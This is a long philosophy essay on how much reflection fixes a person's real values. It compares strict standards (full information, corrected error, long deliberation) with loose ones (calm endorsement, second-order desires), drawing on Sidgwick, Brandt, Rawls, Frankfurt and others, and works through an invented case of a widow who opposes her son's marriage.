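# How much reflection defines a person's real values: strict and loose standards

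## What reflective values are and where the two standards part

A person's reflective values are the values she would hold after a specified kind of reflection. They can differ from what she says she wants today, and many philosophers hold that where they do, the reflective ones are her real values. The two standards require different kinds of reflection. On a strict standard, the reflection must clear away false beliefs, bias, manipulation and failures of imagination, and then go on to long, deliberate reasoning. On a loose standard, she need only endorse the value after ordinary, calm consideration from her current point of view. "Strict" and "loose" are shorthand for the two ends of a range, not names of schools of philosophy, and many proposals fall in between.

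Both standards depend on idealisation. *Ideals From A Distance*, a dissertation in moral and political philosophy, describes idealisation as representing the world and the people in it as more perfect than they are. It notes that philosophers have often based theories of the good, the just and the right on what informed or rational versions of us would endorse. Applied to one person's values, idealisation means determining what she values from an improved version of her state of mind, such as a better informed or calmer one, rather than from her actual one.

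### Why anyone looks past present wishes

The most obvious reason a person's desires can differ from their real values is error. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting things they would enjoy. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, yet would love it. Moods distort desires for a shorter time. A man who has just lost an argument may want never to see his brother again, but no longer feel that way by breakfast.

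Manipulation can also produce desires. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) gives the example of subliminal advertising that makes people want a silly gadget, and recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and to give you enough doses to satisfy that desire every time. Parfit thought few people would accept the offer.

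People have these doubts about their own wishes too. *Ideal Decisions* (2005) quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who observes that someone who wants a thing but wonders whether it is part of her good typically feels that she knows too little about it, herself or her world, or that she is not thinking well about what she does know.

Some mistakes can be handled without appealing to an idealised self. Heathwood imagines wanting a slice of cherry pie, for its own sake, without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He points out that his actual desires already count against the pie, since eating it would frustrate his desires not to feel sick, to go on a hike and so on. He therefore doesn't need the standard response, which is to count only the desires he would have if he knew and vividly appreciated the facts. Parfit's drug is harder to handle in this way, because the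 daily satisfactions could outweigh any wish to be free of the addiction. The case for idealising is strongest when the distortion affects what a person wants for its own sake.

### Idealising subjectivism, and why realists may reflect too

Some philosophers go further and make reflection the source of value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines this view, idealising subjectivism, as the claim that a thing is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it had she undergone some idealisation procedure. Evaluative attitudes include judgements, commitments, cares and desires. Without the word "because", the definition would also fit a view on which well-informed people recognise values that exist anyway. *Ideal Decisions* presents the choice between these views as a version of Plato's Euthyphro dilemma: is something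 in my interest because my idealised self would choose it, or would he choose it because it is in my interest?

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) offers a closely related view, that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis lists questions this schema raises, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Strict and loose standards are rival answers to the question about conditions.

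Realists about value hold that some things are worth valuing whatever anyone's attitude to them, so they don't need reflection to define value, though they may still use it to discover what is valuable. Sobel recounts the philosopher David Enoch's analogy that it makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, nobody would have that reason to repair it. Enoch meant this as an objection to subjectivists, who improve a person's state of mind before consulting it even though, on their own account, there is no independent truth about value for it to track. Sobel replies that there are still facts to get right about what each option would be like, and that a desire based on a false picture of an option is in a sense not a desire for that option.

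*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* argues against moral realism but still recommends reflection to people who are unsure whether realism is true. If there is an objective morality, the values they would reach when "perfectly wise and informed" can hopefully track it; if there is none, those values still identify something that matters to them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues similarly that groups with a wide range of viewpoints are more likely to discover moral truth, if there is any, and otherwise to converge on principles that survive scrutiny from several perspectives.

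Realists and idealising subjectivists agree less than they seem to here. A realist can, at least in principle, judge a way of reflecting by how reliably it leads to the truth. An idealising subjectivist thinks the result of the reflection is what makes the answer right, so they can't use that test and have to defend each condition on other grounds. Changing the standard can therefore change what is valuable on the subjectivist's view, while on the realist's view it changes only the chance of finding out what is valuable.

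### Four choices inside "strict or loose"

A reflection procedure is a full description of how a person would reflect: the conditions, the help available, the time allowed and how she uses it. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole* describes a generous one, a comfortable retreat with an AI adviser versed in many schools of philosophy and simulations of living as somebody born into a different family. A much simpler procedure would be an hour of quiet with a cup of tea. Such procedures differ in four separate choices, and a proposal can be demanding on one and relaxed on another.

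The strict and loose standards differ partly in which false beliefs they correct. According to Sobel, the philosopher Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, while Lewis required completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Full-information theories require more than either, since the person must know and vividly grasp every fact relevant to the choice.

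A standard also needs a rule for which faults of reasoning to remove. Contradictions and wishful thinking are easy candidates, but fear is harder. We can check whether fear made someone's estimate of whether a bridge will hold worse. But if there is no independent answer to what she should care about, somebody has to decide whether her fear clouds her judgement or is part of what she cares about.

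How long and carefully a person deliberates is a separate question from whether their false beliefs get corrected. A man can earnestly study a cult's scriptures for thirty years and keep all his false beliefs, while someone who reads an accurate timetable can correct a belief with hardly any deliberation. More time is also not clearly better. The same essay on moral uncertainty warns that years alone in an ideal retreat could cause loneliness and boredom that affect the outcome, and that a person who experiments with simulated pleasures could lose centuries to them.

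The last choice is whether the person's own standards or an outsider's govern the procedure. This choice is easy to miss because most discussions imagine someone who wants to be better informed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that many fanatics reject the premise that knowing more should change beliefs, and that they may picture their improved selves as more devout and unwavering. If their own standards govern the procedure, it may never include the facts that would correct them. An outsider's standards would bring in those facts, but fanatics could fairly ask why the resulting values count as theirs.

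Many philosophers try to limit this worry by allowing only procedural conditions, which govern how a person reflects but do not dictate which values she must reach. Sobel illustrates this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order, and they can run the test double-blind. They can do all this without assuming that she ought to prefer any particular flavour.

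Conditions on reflection about values are seldom so neutral. Some theorists expect full and vivid information to rid people of a desire to torture kittens. Heathwood reports a suspicion that these theorists may be unconsciously assuming a procedure that removes desires for things it is not good to get, which would build the conclusion into the condition. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel cites as an opponent, goes further and holds that we cannot choose among the possible idealisations without looking at their results. The ice-cream test is good evidence that Ripstein's claim is too strong for matters of taste, where an accurate experience of each option is most of what a person needs, but it is weaker evidence about custom, loyalty or faith.

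### A mother and a marriage

An invented case illustrates the choices. A widow opposes her only son's engagement to a woman from another country. She believes that the law there gives a husband's property to his wife's family, and that foreign fathers never see their children again after a divorce. Both beliefs are false. She is also afraid of growing old alone, a fear that is close to panic at night but only a worry on a quiet afternoon. Finally, people in her village marry into families that their grandparents knew. She did so herself and wants the same for her son for its own sake, regardless of what she believes about the bride's country. When her sister asks her about the marriage on a quiet afternoon, she says that she has thought about it and is still opposed.

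The table shows what remains of her opposition under four standards. Correction applies to her calm state of mind, not her state at three in the morning.

| Standard | Opposition from false beliefs | Opposition from fear | Opposition from custom | Is she still against the marriage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present wish | Remains | Remains | Remains | Yes |
| Calm endorsement | Remains | Weaker | Remains | Yes |
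| Corrected beliefs | Gone | *Not settled* | Remains | *Not settled* |
| Correction, then years of deliberation | Gone | *Not settled* | *Not settled* | *Not settled* |

Calm takes the panic out of her fear but leaves both false beliefs in place, including the one about foreign property law. Correcting the beliefs removes whatever rested on them. We can't tell from the facts given how much of her fear that includes, since her son may really move abroad. We also can't tell whether her attachment to custom alone would make her oppose the marriage or only regret it.

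Some of these gaps are ordinary ignorance, and a longer talk with the widow would fill them. It may not fill the entry for custom after years of deliberation. She might come to see the village custom as a way of keeping family close, which a daughter-in-law from abroad could do as well as anyone. Or she might find that the custom is what she cares about most. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole* distinguishes conservative reflection, in which a person protects the convictions they already have, from open-minded reflection, in which they hold off forming convictions. The widow's answer could depend on which she adopts. If no single answer follows even from everything there is to know about her, her values on this point are under-defined.

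All four rows are based on her own standards. An outsider might class attachment to custom as a prejudice and remove it along with the false beliefs, and the custom column would then read "gone" from the third row down. That condition would name a value she must give up, so it would not be procedural.

### Values, welfare and rightness

Suppose the widow is well informed, has thought about the marriage for years, and still opposes it out of attachment to custom. Then opposing it is one of her values. That opposition may be bad for her, though, if she loses her son over it. It may also be morally wrong, because the marriage is his to decide. What a person values, what is good for her and what is morally right are different questions, and much of the literature on idealisation fails to keep them separate.

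Heathwood collects cases that separate what a person values from what is good for her. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but the two never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. Parfit found it implausible that the recovery made his own life go better, although some philosophers accept that it did. Robert Adams adds people who tell the truth for nobody else's benefit, even though it harms them greatly. Another argument appeals to self-sacrifice. If whatever a well-informed person most wants to do is best for her, then nobody can knowingly and willingly sacrifice her own interests. Heathwood thinks a desire theory can avoid this conclusion by adding up all the desires an act satisfies and frustrates over a life, since the act she most prefers may still leave her with less satisfaction in total.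 But that reply also relies on a difference between what she prefers on the whole and what is good for her.

The standards in the widow's table grew out of different questions. Economists first used present wishes as a guide to welfare. Heathwood describes how early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou treated desires as a measurable sign of satisfaction, and how later ones took welfare to be getting what one prefers. Corrected and fully informed desire was also mostly a theory of welfare. Its classic statement comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who considered defining a person's good as what she would desire if she had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it, though he did not finally accept the view. John Rawls later defined a person's good by the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on the relevant facts. Sobel places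 Richard Brandt and Railton in the same tradition, and says Williams and Lewis developed comparable accounts of reasons for action.

Calm endorsement is best known from moral theory. Rawls used considered judgements, which a person makes calmly, with confidence and without a distorting personal stake, to determine what justice requires. His method, reflective equilibrium, involves adjusting both judgements and principles until they support one another. The essay on moral uncertainty describes very long deliberation, which is meant for someone trying to work out which moral view to hold. Of all these proposals, idealising subjectivism and Lewis's schema come closest to directly addressing what is of value to someone.

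An objection to a standard as a theory of welfare may not count against it as an account of what a person values. Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Full information might not change his mind, and many people find it hard to believe that he is living well. This is a problem for informed desire as a theory of his welfare, but it gives no reason to doubt that he values counting grass.

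## Strict standards: full information, corrected error and long deliberation

The main strict definitions come from theories of welfare, reasons and morality, but each can serve as a standard for reflective values if we ask which of their present values a person would keep under the conditions it sets.

### Foreseeing and imagining the consequences

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, rejects the view that a man's good is whatever he desires. A man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him, or revenge when he knows that reconciliation would serve him better. His knowledge doesn't stop him, because he foresees the bad effects without feeling them in advance. Other desires have no bad side effects, but the thing he wanted disappoints him when he gets it. His desires are therefore a guide to his good only if he forecasts the results of satisfying them emotionally as well as intellectually.

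Sidgwick adds the condition that a person's good includes what she would desire if she judged it attainable. A prudent person learns to suppress desires for things out of her reach, such as perfect health or great fame, but she doesn't think those things are any less good. Without this condition, they would stop counting as good for her once she stopped desiring them.

A person's good over a whole life is harder to define. Sidgwick points out that a lack of later regret doesn't show that someone chose well, because some conduct changes what people want. A man can come to prefer lesser goods to greater ones and die without regrets after the life of a "contented pig". Sidgwick's fuller definition therefore relies on the man's present desires. His future good on the whole is what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, all the consequences of every course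 open to him.

This standard would rule out the wish for champagne or revenge, and any other desire that depends on an overly favorable view of its object. It would keep every desire a person would still have after foreseeing the consequences, however strange, because the definition refers only to facts, actual or hypothetical. Sidgwick thought it closer to common sense to include reason, so that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and he considered only his own existence. Later theorists such as Brandt and Railton did not add this requirement.

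In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton treats a person's idealised self as an adviser. He asks what she would want her actual self to want if she were to find herself in her actual self's position, rather than what she would want for herself. For example, a woman who knew every street in a city would not want a map, but her actual self, who is lost, needs one.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would upset his stomach further. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings and makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie finds them unappealing.

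Lonnie wants the milk largely to feel better, so a pharmacist could correct his error in one sentence. The definition covers much more than errors like this, since Lonnie-Plus might also advise him to give up aims he pursues for their own sake. Railton limited such advice by arguing, in a passage that Sobel (2017) quotes in *How to be a Subjectivist*, that nothing is intrinsically valuable for a person unless it would have some appeal for him if he were thinking rationally and knew what it involved.

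### Desires that survive the facts

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), treated desires as things people learn and can unlearn. He wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what it is rational to desire, and his test for a rational desire was a process he named "cognitive psychotherapy". As Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person confronts a desire by repeatedly bringing relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it, and irrational if it could not survive.

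Brandt took the idea from actual therapies but removed much of what therapists do. He ruled out any influence from evaluative language, rewards, punishments, artificially induced relaxation or the prestige of another person. Sennett explains that Brandt thought each of these could bring in outside values, when only facts and logic should influence the patient.

According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the patient's information is also limited to the accepted science of her day, factual claims supported by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. A patient in 1850 would therefore have reflected with the medicine of 1850. This makes Brandt's test less demanding than Sidgwick's perfect forecast, and some false beliefs could survive it.

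Brandt described four kinds of mistaken desire, and Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, gives examples of them:

- **False belief.** Someone wants to become a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want lifelong financial security for him, when they care more about whether he is happy.
- **Advertising or culture.** Someone dislikes a low-prestige occupation that she might find quite satisfying in practice.
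- **Untypical examples.** A dog once bit someone, and he now assumes that all dogs are apt to bite.
- **Early deprivation.** Childhood poverty leaves someone with a drive to accumulate wealth.

The first of these is the most likely to be deleted, because the desire depends on a belief that evidence can overturn. Deletion is much less certain for the last. Piper doubts that thinking about early poverty would end a desire for a wealthy lifestyle. Such reflection might strengthen the desire by giving the person a reason to congratulate herself, or the desire might be so deep in her character that nothing could remove it.

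Some desires resist change because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and Brandt accepted that these count as rational by his definition. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. An alcoholic may lose his job, his family and his friends, know exactly why, and still want to drink. Knowing the facts hasn't removed his desire, so it counts as rational. If a severely psychotic patient did not respond to information at all, all her desires would count as rational too.

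Brandt's definitions allow this because they count any desire that is not irrational as rational. Sennett suggests three groups instead: irrational desires, which the process would alter; rational ones, which it would create or strengthen; and non-rational ones, which it would leave alone. This seems an improvement for anyone trying to identify a person's real values. A desire may survive exposure to the facts because the person cares deeply about its object, or only because it is hard to change, and Brandt's definitions make it rational in either case.

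The economist John Harsanyi drew a similar distinction to decide which preferences utilitarians should try to satisfy. A person's manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, and they may depend on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that would do nothing for it, although his informed preference is for the one that works.

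In the same paper Harsanyi also excludes "spurious" preferences. Some neurotics compulsively wash their hands many times a day, which he thinks is contrary to their true preferences. Other people pretend to have fashionable tastes and eventually convince themselves that they do. Harsanyi's test would exclude a compulsion even if no fact could shift it, whereas Brandt's would keep it. But to tell a compulsion from a strong desire, Harsanyi appeals to what the person wants "at a deeper level", which is close to what the definition was supposed to explain.

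Harsanyi's standard is strict about information, but it lets the person decide, even in a harder case such as drug addiction. Harsanyi holds that if an addict decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and shows that he means it by seeking medical help, then quitting is his informed preference, even if he rarely has the willpower to do it. If another addict considers the same facts carefully and decides to continue, Harsanyi holds that we have to accept that too.

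Harsanyi held that even after careful thought, a person's true preferences might include sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians should leave these preferences out when they add up what is good for society, and that nobody is obliged to help satisfy them.

### Coherence and impartiality

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defines what a person has reason to do as what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. To be fully rational, she must have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones and deliberate correctly. Correct deliberation includes looking for general desires that would explain and justify her more specific ones, so that her desires form a maximally informed, coherent and unified set. Smith also expects that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires.

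Suppose a woman gives money to a local children's hospital, a school and a fund for flood victims. She might come to see that she supports all three because she cares about protecting children from harm. That general desire could give her a reason to help children in countries she has never thought about. It could also count against an old attachment to a club that is unrelated to anything else she cares about. The attachment contradicts nothing and involves no false belief, but she may lose it as she tries to unify her desires. Smith's standard can therefore remove values that Sidgwick's would keep.

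Roderick Firth's ideal observer is the most demanding figure in this literature, and Firth designed him for a different purpose. In his 1952 article Firth analysed the meaning of moral statements. As Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, reports, he held that to apply an ethical term to something is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth's observer has these traits:

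- He is omniscient about non-ethical facts.
- He is omnipercipient, meaning that he can vividly imagine all those facts at once.
- He is disinterested, with no special stake in any particular person or thing.
- He is dispassionate, free of emotions such as jealousy or personal love that are directed at particular people.
- He is consistent.
- In all other respects he is normal.

The ideal observer's omniscience covers only non-ethical facts, because otherwise the definition would be circular. Taliaferro (2005) explains in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* that the theory has to tell us more than that an act is right if a being who knows all the moral facts would approve of it. Taliaferro also reports the objection that some circularity remains, since impartiality is itself a moral ideal.

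Firth's observer would remove far too much to serve as a standard for one person's values. The widow in the previous section cares about her son's marriage because he is her son. A disinterested and dispassionate version of her would care about it no more than about any stranger's. That may be the right attitude for judging whether she may interfere, but we can't use it to determine what she values.

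A limited form of impartiality fits better. Ben-Moshe argues that Firth's observer is too remote from human sensibilities for us to know his reactions or see why they should bind us, and returns to the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. Smith's "impartial spectator" is a bystander whom people imagine by drawing on their experience of judging others and being judged. In Ben-Moshe's reading, this spectator at first corrects misinformation and self-interest but may share the prejudices of their society. In a slaveholding society, he might consider only the interests of slaveholders. People can later imagine a spectator who considers everyone affected.

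This kind of correction can affect a person's values without removing her attachments. The widow could ask whether she has judged her son's fiancée more harshly than she would judge a girl from the village, and still love her son more than other people's sons.

### The definitions compared

The table compares what each definition requires. "Not specified" means that the condition is not a separate part of the definition.

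| Definition | Information | Correction of reasoning | Imagination | Duration | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick's good on the whole | All consequences of every available course | Not specified, though his preferred version adds harmony with reason | Full, including emotion | None; the forecast is complete at the moment of choice | Between moments of one's life, not between people |
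| Firth's ideal observer | All non-ethical facts | Consistency | Full, of all facts at once | Not specified | Full |
| Brandt's rational desire | The science of the day and public evidence | Logic, without pressure from prestige, praise or reward | Repeated and ideally vivid | No fixed length, but repetition takes time | Not specified |
| Harsanyi's true preferences | All relevant facts | The greatest possible care, in a favourable state of mind | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
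| Railton's adviser | Complete knowledge of the person and her circumstances | No mistakes in choosing means | Full | Not specified | Not specified |
| Michael Smith's fully rational self | All relevant truths and no false beliefs | Coherence and unity among desires | Part of good deliberation | Not specified | Not specified |

### Where the demand for long deliberation comes from

None of these definitions sets a length of time. Sidgwick's chooser foresees everything at once, and Lonnie-Plus has complete knowledge from the start. Sidgwick and Railton could stipulate the improved state of mind because they were writing definitions, not designing a course of reflection for people to follow. Time matters when we ask how an actual person could get anywhere near that state.

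Strict standards call for long deliberation partly because people absorb facts slowly. Brandt asked for facts to be considered repeatedly because learning a fact once often does little to change a desire. A smoker may have read the warning on the packet thousands of times and still not feel its force until a friend falls ill. Imagining another way of life takes even longer, and may partly require living that way for a while. Impartiality also takes practice. Ben-Moshe quotes Adam Smith's remark that people's idea of the impartial spectator is "gradually formed" from watching their own conduct and that of others.

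Michael Smith's coherence condition adds much more work. Someone with 20 separate commitments has 190 pairs to compare. Some conflicts appear only among three commitments at a time, and there are 1,140 groups of three. Whenever she revises one commitment, she has to recheck 19 pairs, which may lead to another revision. A person in a hurry will resolve only the conflicts she happens to notice.

A person who knows all the relevant facts may still not have considered all the relevant arguments. She could know everything about how farm animals live without ever asking whether it matters that they belong to another species. She has to think of that question, or meet someone who has, and then follow the argument through. A strict definition could require her to have considered every relevant argument as well as every relevant fact. Nobody can meet that condition, so a long period of thinking, talking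 and reading is used as a substitute.

The most ambitious proposals for long reflection came from people concerned with decisions that would be hard to reverse. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that humanity should first make itself safe and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for advanced AI, would rely on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. When a mistake could last forever, even a small chance of finding it may justify a long delay. That is a reason to take care before acting, but it does not show that the values a person reaches after a hundred years are more her own than those she reached after ten.

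### The case for strictness

Sobel uses an example familiar in the field to show how a desire can mislead us about what we have good reason to do. A woman picks up what she reasonably believes is a gin and tonic, but the glass contains petrol. If a friend told her, she would put it down and deny that she had ever wanted to drink petrol. The main argument for strict standards extends her reaction to values in general. It holds that if a value depends on a mistake, its holder would disown it once she saw the mistake, and that a value she would disown for that reason was never really hers.

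Taliaferro notes that, in moral judgement, it would be peculiar to disapprove of an act while believing that you would approve of it if you were impartial, knew more of the relevant facts and understood how everyone affected felt. It seems just as peculiar to say, "I care about this, but only because I have got the facts wrong." These statements are odd when a person already suspects the error. The strict standard extends the same reasoning to errors she hasn't noticed, which is reasonable for most people, since they already accept that they make mistakes they can't see.

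Ordinary behaviour also gives strict standards some support. Lewis suggested, as Sobel reports, that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully, and that they trust their desires more the better they know the options. David Enoch replied that people do this because they implicitly believe in values independent of their desires, and think that knowing the options better helps them detect those values. Even if he is right, strict standards extend something people already do when they doubt their wishes. But people usually stop after finding out a little more, so this habit does not directly support a demand for complete information.

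Defenders of strict standards also have to explain why their conditions reveal a person's values when others would not. Sobel points out that we could privilege the desires a person has on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat or when on heroin. These conditions are procedural in the sense that they don't presuppose that particular things are worth wanting, but they are arbitrary. An accurate picture of an option is not arbitrary, because it helps show whether the person cares about the option itself or about something they have confused with it. Sobel doesn't claim that everyone will accept this test of their own concerns, since people can be wrong about how to find out what they care about.

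The argument from disowned mistakes supports correcting errors much more strongly than it supports long deliberation. The woman with the petrol needs to learn only one fact to correct her mistake. She would need to deliberate at length only for mistakes she could not discover more quickly.

Defenders of strictness also appeal to adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what seems possible. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen raised the more serious worry that people in lasting poverty or subjection may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, and that their modest wishes then make their situation look acceptable.

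A woman might grow up in a place where girls do not go to school, hear from her family that study damages women's health, and say calmly at thirty that she never wanted an education. Calm reflection is unlikely to change her answer, because she would rely on the beliefs and hopes her upbringing gave her. It is also unlikely to undo successful manipulation, which can leave its victim composed.

A strict standard can do more for her by correcting the false belief about health and requiring her to imagine an educated life in detail. Under Sidgwick's clause about attainability, we would then consider what she would want if school had been open to her. She might still prefer the life she has, but we would have much stronger grounds than we do now for counting that preference as one of her real values.

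Some adaptive preferences are not mistakes. A violinist who loses the use of one hand may take up teaching and come to love it more than performing. She would never have wanted to teach if she could still play, but she knows exactly what she lost. Elster distinguished deliberately reshaping one's own desires from the unnoticed change in the fable. A standard that excluded every preference shaped by constraint would exclude her love of teaching, but one that excluded only preferences that depend on error or poor imagination would keep it.

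That more careful standard also has a gap. Suppose the woman who never went to school learns all the facts and vividly imagines the alternative, but early training has made the thought of studying distasteful to her, and no information can change that. Brandt's test would count her aversion as rational. Sidgwick's definition helps little, because it guards against choices that would corrupt a person's desires later, and her upbringing shaped hers long ago. To rule out the aversion, a standard would need a further condition on how a desire arose. Somebody would then have to decide which upbringings count as distorting, and her parents and a schoolteacher would probably disagree.

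## Looser standards: calm judgement and endorsement from where one stands

Several accounts of values and reasons require far less than complete knowledge or years of deliberation. They range from one that requires a difficult act of imagination to one that allows a person to make a desire her own for almost any reason, or for none. Like the strict definitions, most of these accounts need some changes before we can use them as standards for reflective values.

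### Wanting to want something

Lewis comes closest to the strict end. He held that values are what we would value under ideal conditions. For him, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, and the ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it.

The first claim deals with unwelcome cravings. A smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't want it does not value smoking. The second deals with things that attract people from a distance. A man who feels drawn to life in a monastery values that life if he would still want to want it after picturing, as vividly as he can, the bell before dawn, the silent meals and the children he will not have, as well as the chanting that first attracted him. He does not need the complete knowledge that Railton gave Lonnie-Plus.

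These conditions don't specify what he should care about, and Lewis resisted adding any that would. Michael Smith, who shared a 1989 symposium with Lewis, suggested a "principle of limited altruism", which holds that relieving someone's pain when you can is desirable to some degree. Smith argued that if this principle is valid, anyone who knows he could relieve a person's pain and has no desire to do so violates a norm of reason. Lewis thought it "won't help to juggle terms" by counting a disposition to value the right things as part of rationality. If a man vividly pictures a stranger's toothache that he knows he could relieve, and remains unmoved, Smith would call him irrational, provided the principle is valid, but Lewis's conditions would not require him to care.

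Lewis's theory allows for mistakes, since we can be wrong about what we would value under his conditions. But Lewis conceded that it comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

### Reasoning from existing motives

In *Internal and External Reasons*, Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motives they already have. Those motives include desires, loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response. The person might deliberate by finding the means to an end, fitting several projects into one life, or deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more. They might also imagine an outcome in detail, which can create a new desire or destroy an old one. Sound deliberation can't depend on a false belief, so a woman who mistakes a glass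 of petrol for gin has no reason to drink it.

Williams's best-known example is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thought the family's claim is false unless Owen could reach the decision to join by deliberating from some motive of his own. He also accepted that someone who needs medicine, and fully understands this, has no reason to take it if deliberating from their existing motives could not lead them to want to.

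If we used this account as a standard for reflective values, we would correct the widow's false beliefs about foreign law and let her keep the village custom. She would not have to explore unfamiliar ways of life unless something she already cares about gave her a reason to. The standard is also vague, since, as Williams accepted, there is no sharp boundary between deliberation and inspiration or conversion. If the widow spent a week in the bride's home town and came back delighted with foreign marriages, we might struggle to say whether she had reasoned her way there or had simply been charmed by the town.

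### From calm judgements to every argument

Rawls started from considered judgements, which a person must make calmly and without a distorting personal stake. The first requirement rules out what the widow thinks about the marriage when she is upset at three in the morning. The second may also cast doubt on what she thinks when she is calm in the afternoon, since she stands to lose her son's company.

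Considered judgements may still conflict, and reflective equilibrium is meant to resolve such conflicts. Suppose a man believes that he may leave his house to his children, that hereditary monarchy is unjust, and that a friend did wrong by hiring his nephew over a better candidate. He might conclude that people may favour their relatives with what they own but not with a position that serves others. Then he remembers that the friend owns the firm outright. He now has to change either the principle or his verdict on the friend, which could take him only an afternoon. Rawls called the result narrow reflective equilibrium.

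To reach wide reflective equilibrium, the man would also have to consider principles he finds less appealing and the arguments for them. One such principle is that nobody deserves a better start in life because of who their parents are. If he finds the argument for it convincing, he may give up his belief in inheritance, which he never had to question in the narrow version. Rawls's ideal requires considering every conception of justice the man might plausibly adopt and all the relevant philosophical arguments, and Rawls doubted that anyone could reach it. The philosopher Norman Daniels later added background theories about people and society, which also brought in more facts.

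Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium can serve as a loose standard in its narrow version or a strict one in its wide version. The narrow version removes panic, self-interest and inconsistency, but it keeps any false belief that a calm and consistent person can hold. The wide version requires the exhaustive search through arguments that makes strict standards take so long to meet.

### Endorsing one's own desires

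Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), sets a looser standard than any of these. He wants to explain what makes someone a person and what makes her will free. Other animals have desires, he argues, but only people seem to have second-order desires, meaning that they want to have some desires and be rid of others.

A second-order desire isn't always an endorsement. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so he can understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. When a person wants a desire to move her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

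He illustrates the idea with three addicts who all have the same irresistible craving:

- **The unwilling addict** wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. By taking sides he makes that desire "more truly his own".
- **The willing addict** is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded.
- **The wanton addict** may feel the same conflict as the unwilling one, but doesn't care which desire prevails.

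Applied to values, this standard removes only the desires that a person does not want to be moved by. Frankfurt notes in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, without seriously considering what is at stake, and he places no restriction on the basis for them. The origin of a desire also matters little. In another footnote, he supposes that somebody deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and concludes that the addict and that person may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug.

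People can still go wrong under this account. Frankfurt says they can be as ambivalent or self-deceived about their second-order desires as about any others. If those desires conflict severely enough, a person may have no settled volition.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, questioned why second-order desires should have any special authority. They are still desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires, and a person might care as little about which second-order desire wins as the wanton does about which of his cravings wins. Frankfurt had anticipated the threat of an endless series of higher-order desires, and answered that a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this was an arbitrary refusal to continue the series. Sobel reports a similar complaint from Michael Smith, that theories of reasons in the tradition of David Hume have no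 rationale for favouring second-order desires over whichever desire is stronger. The complaint also applies to Lewis's claim that valuing is desiring to desire.

Watson holds that values come from judging what is worth doing. People usually first ask which course of action is best, and only then want to act on the desires that fit the answer. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket. The player attaches no value at all to injuring his opponent, rather than a small value that other considerations outweigh.

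Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends they would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits it is something of a fiction that most people have a coherent life plan ready to state. But everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend, and Watson identifies their values with these. Someone who is never inclined to act on a professed value does not really hold it.

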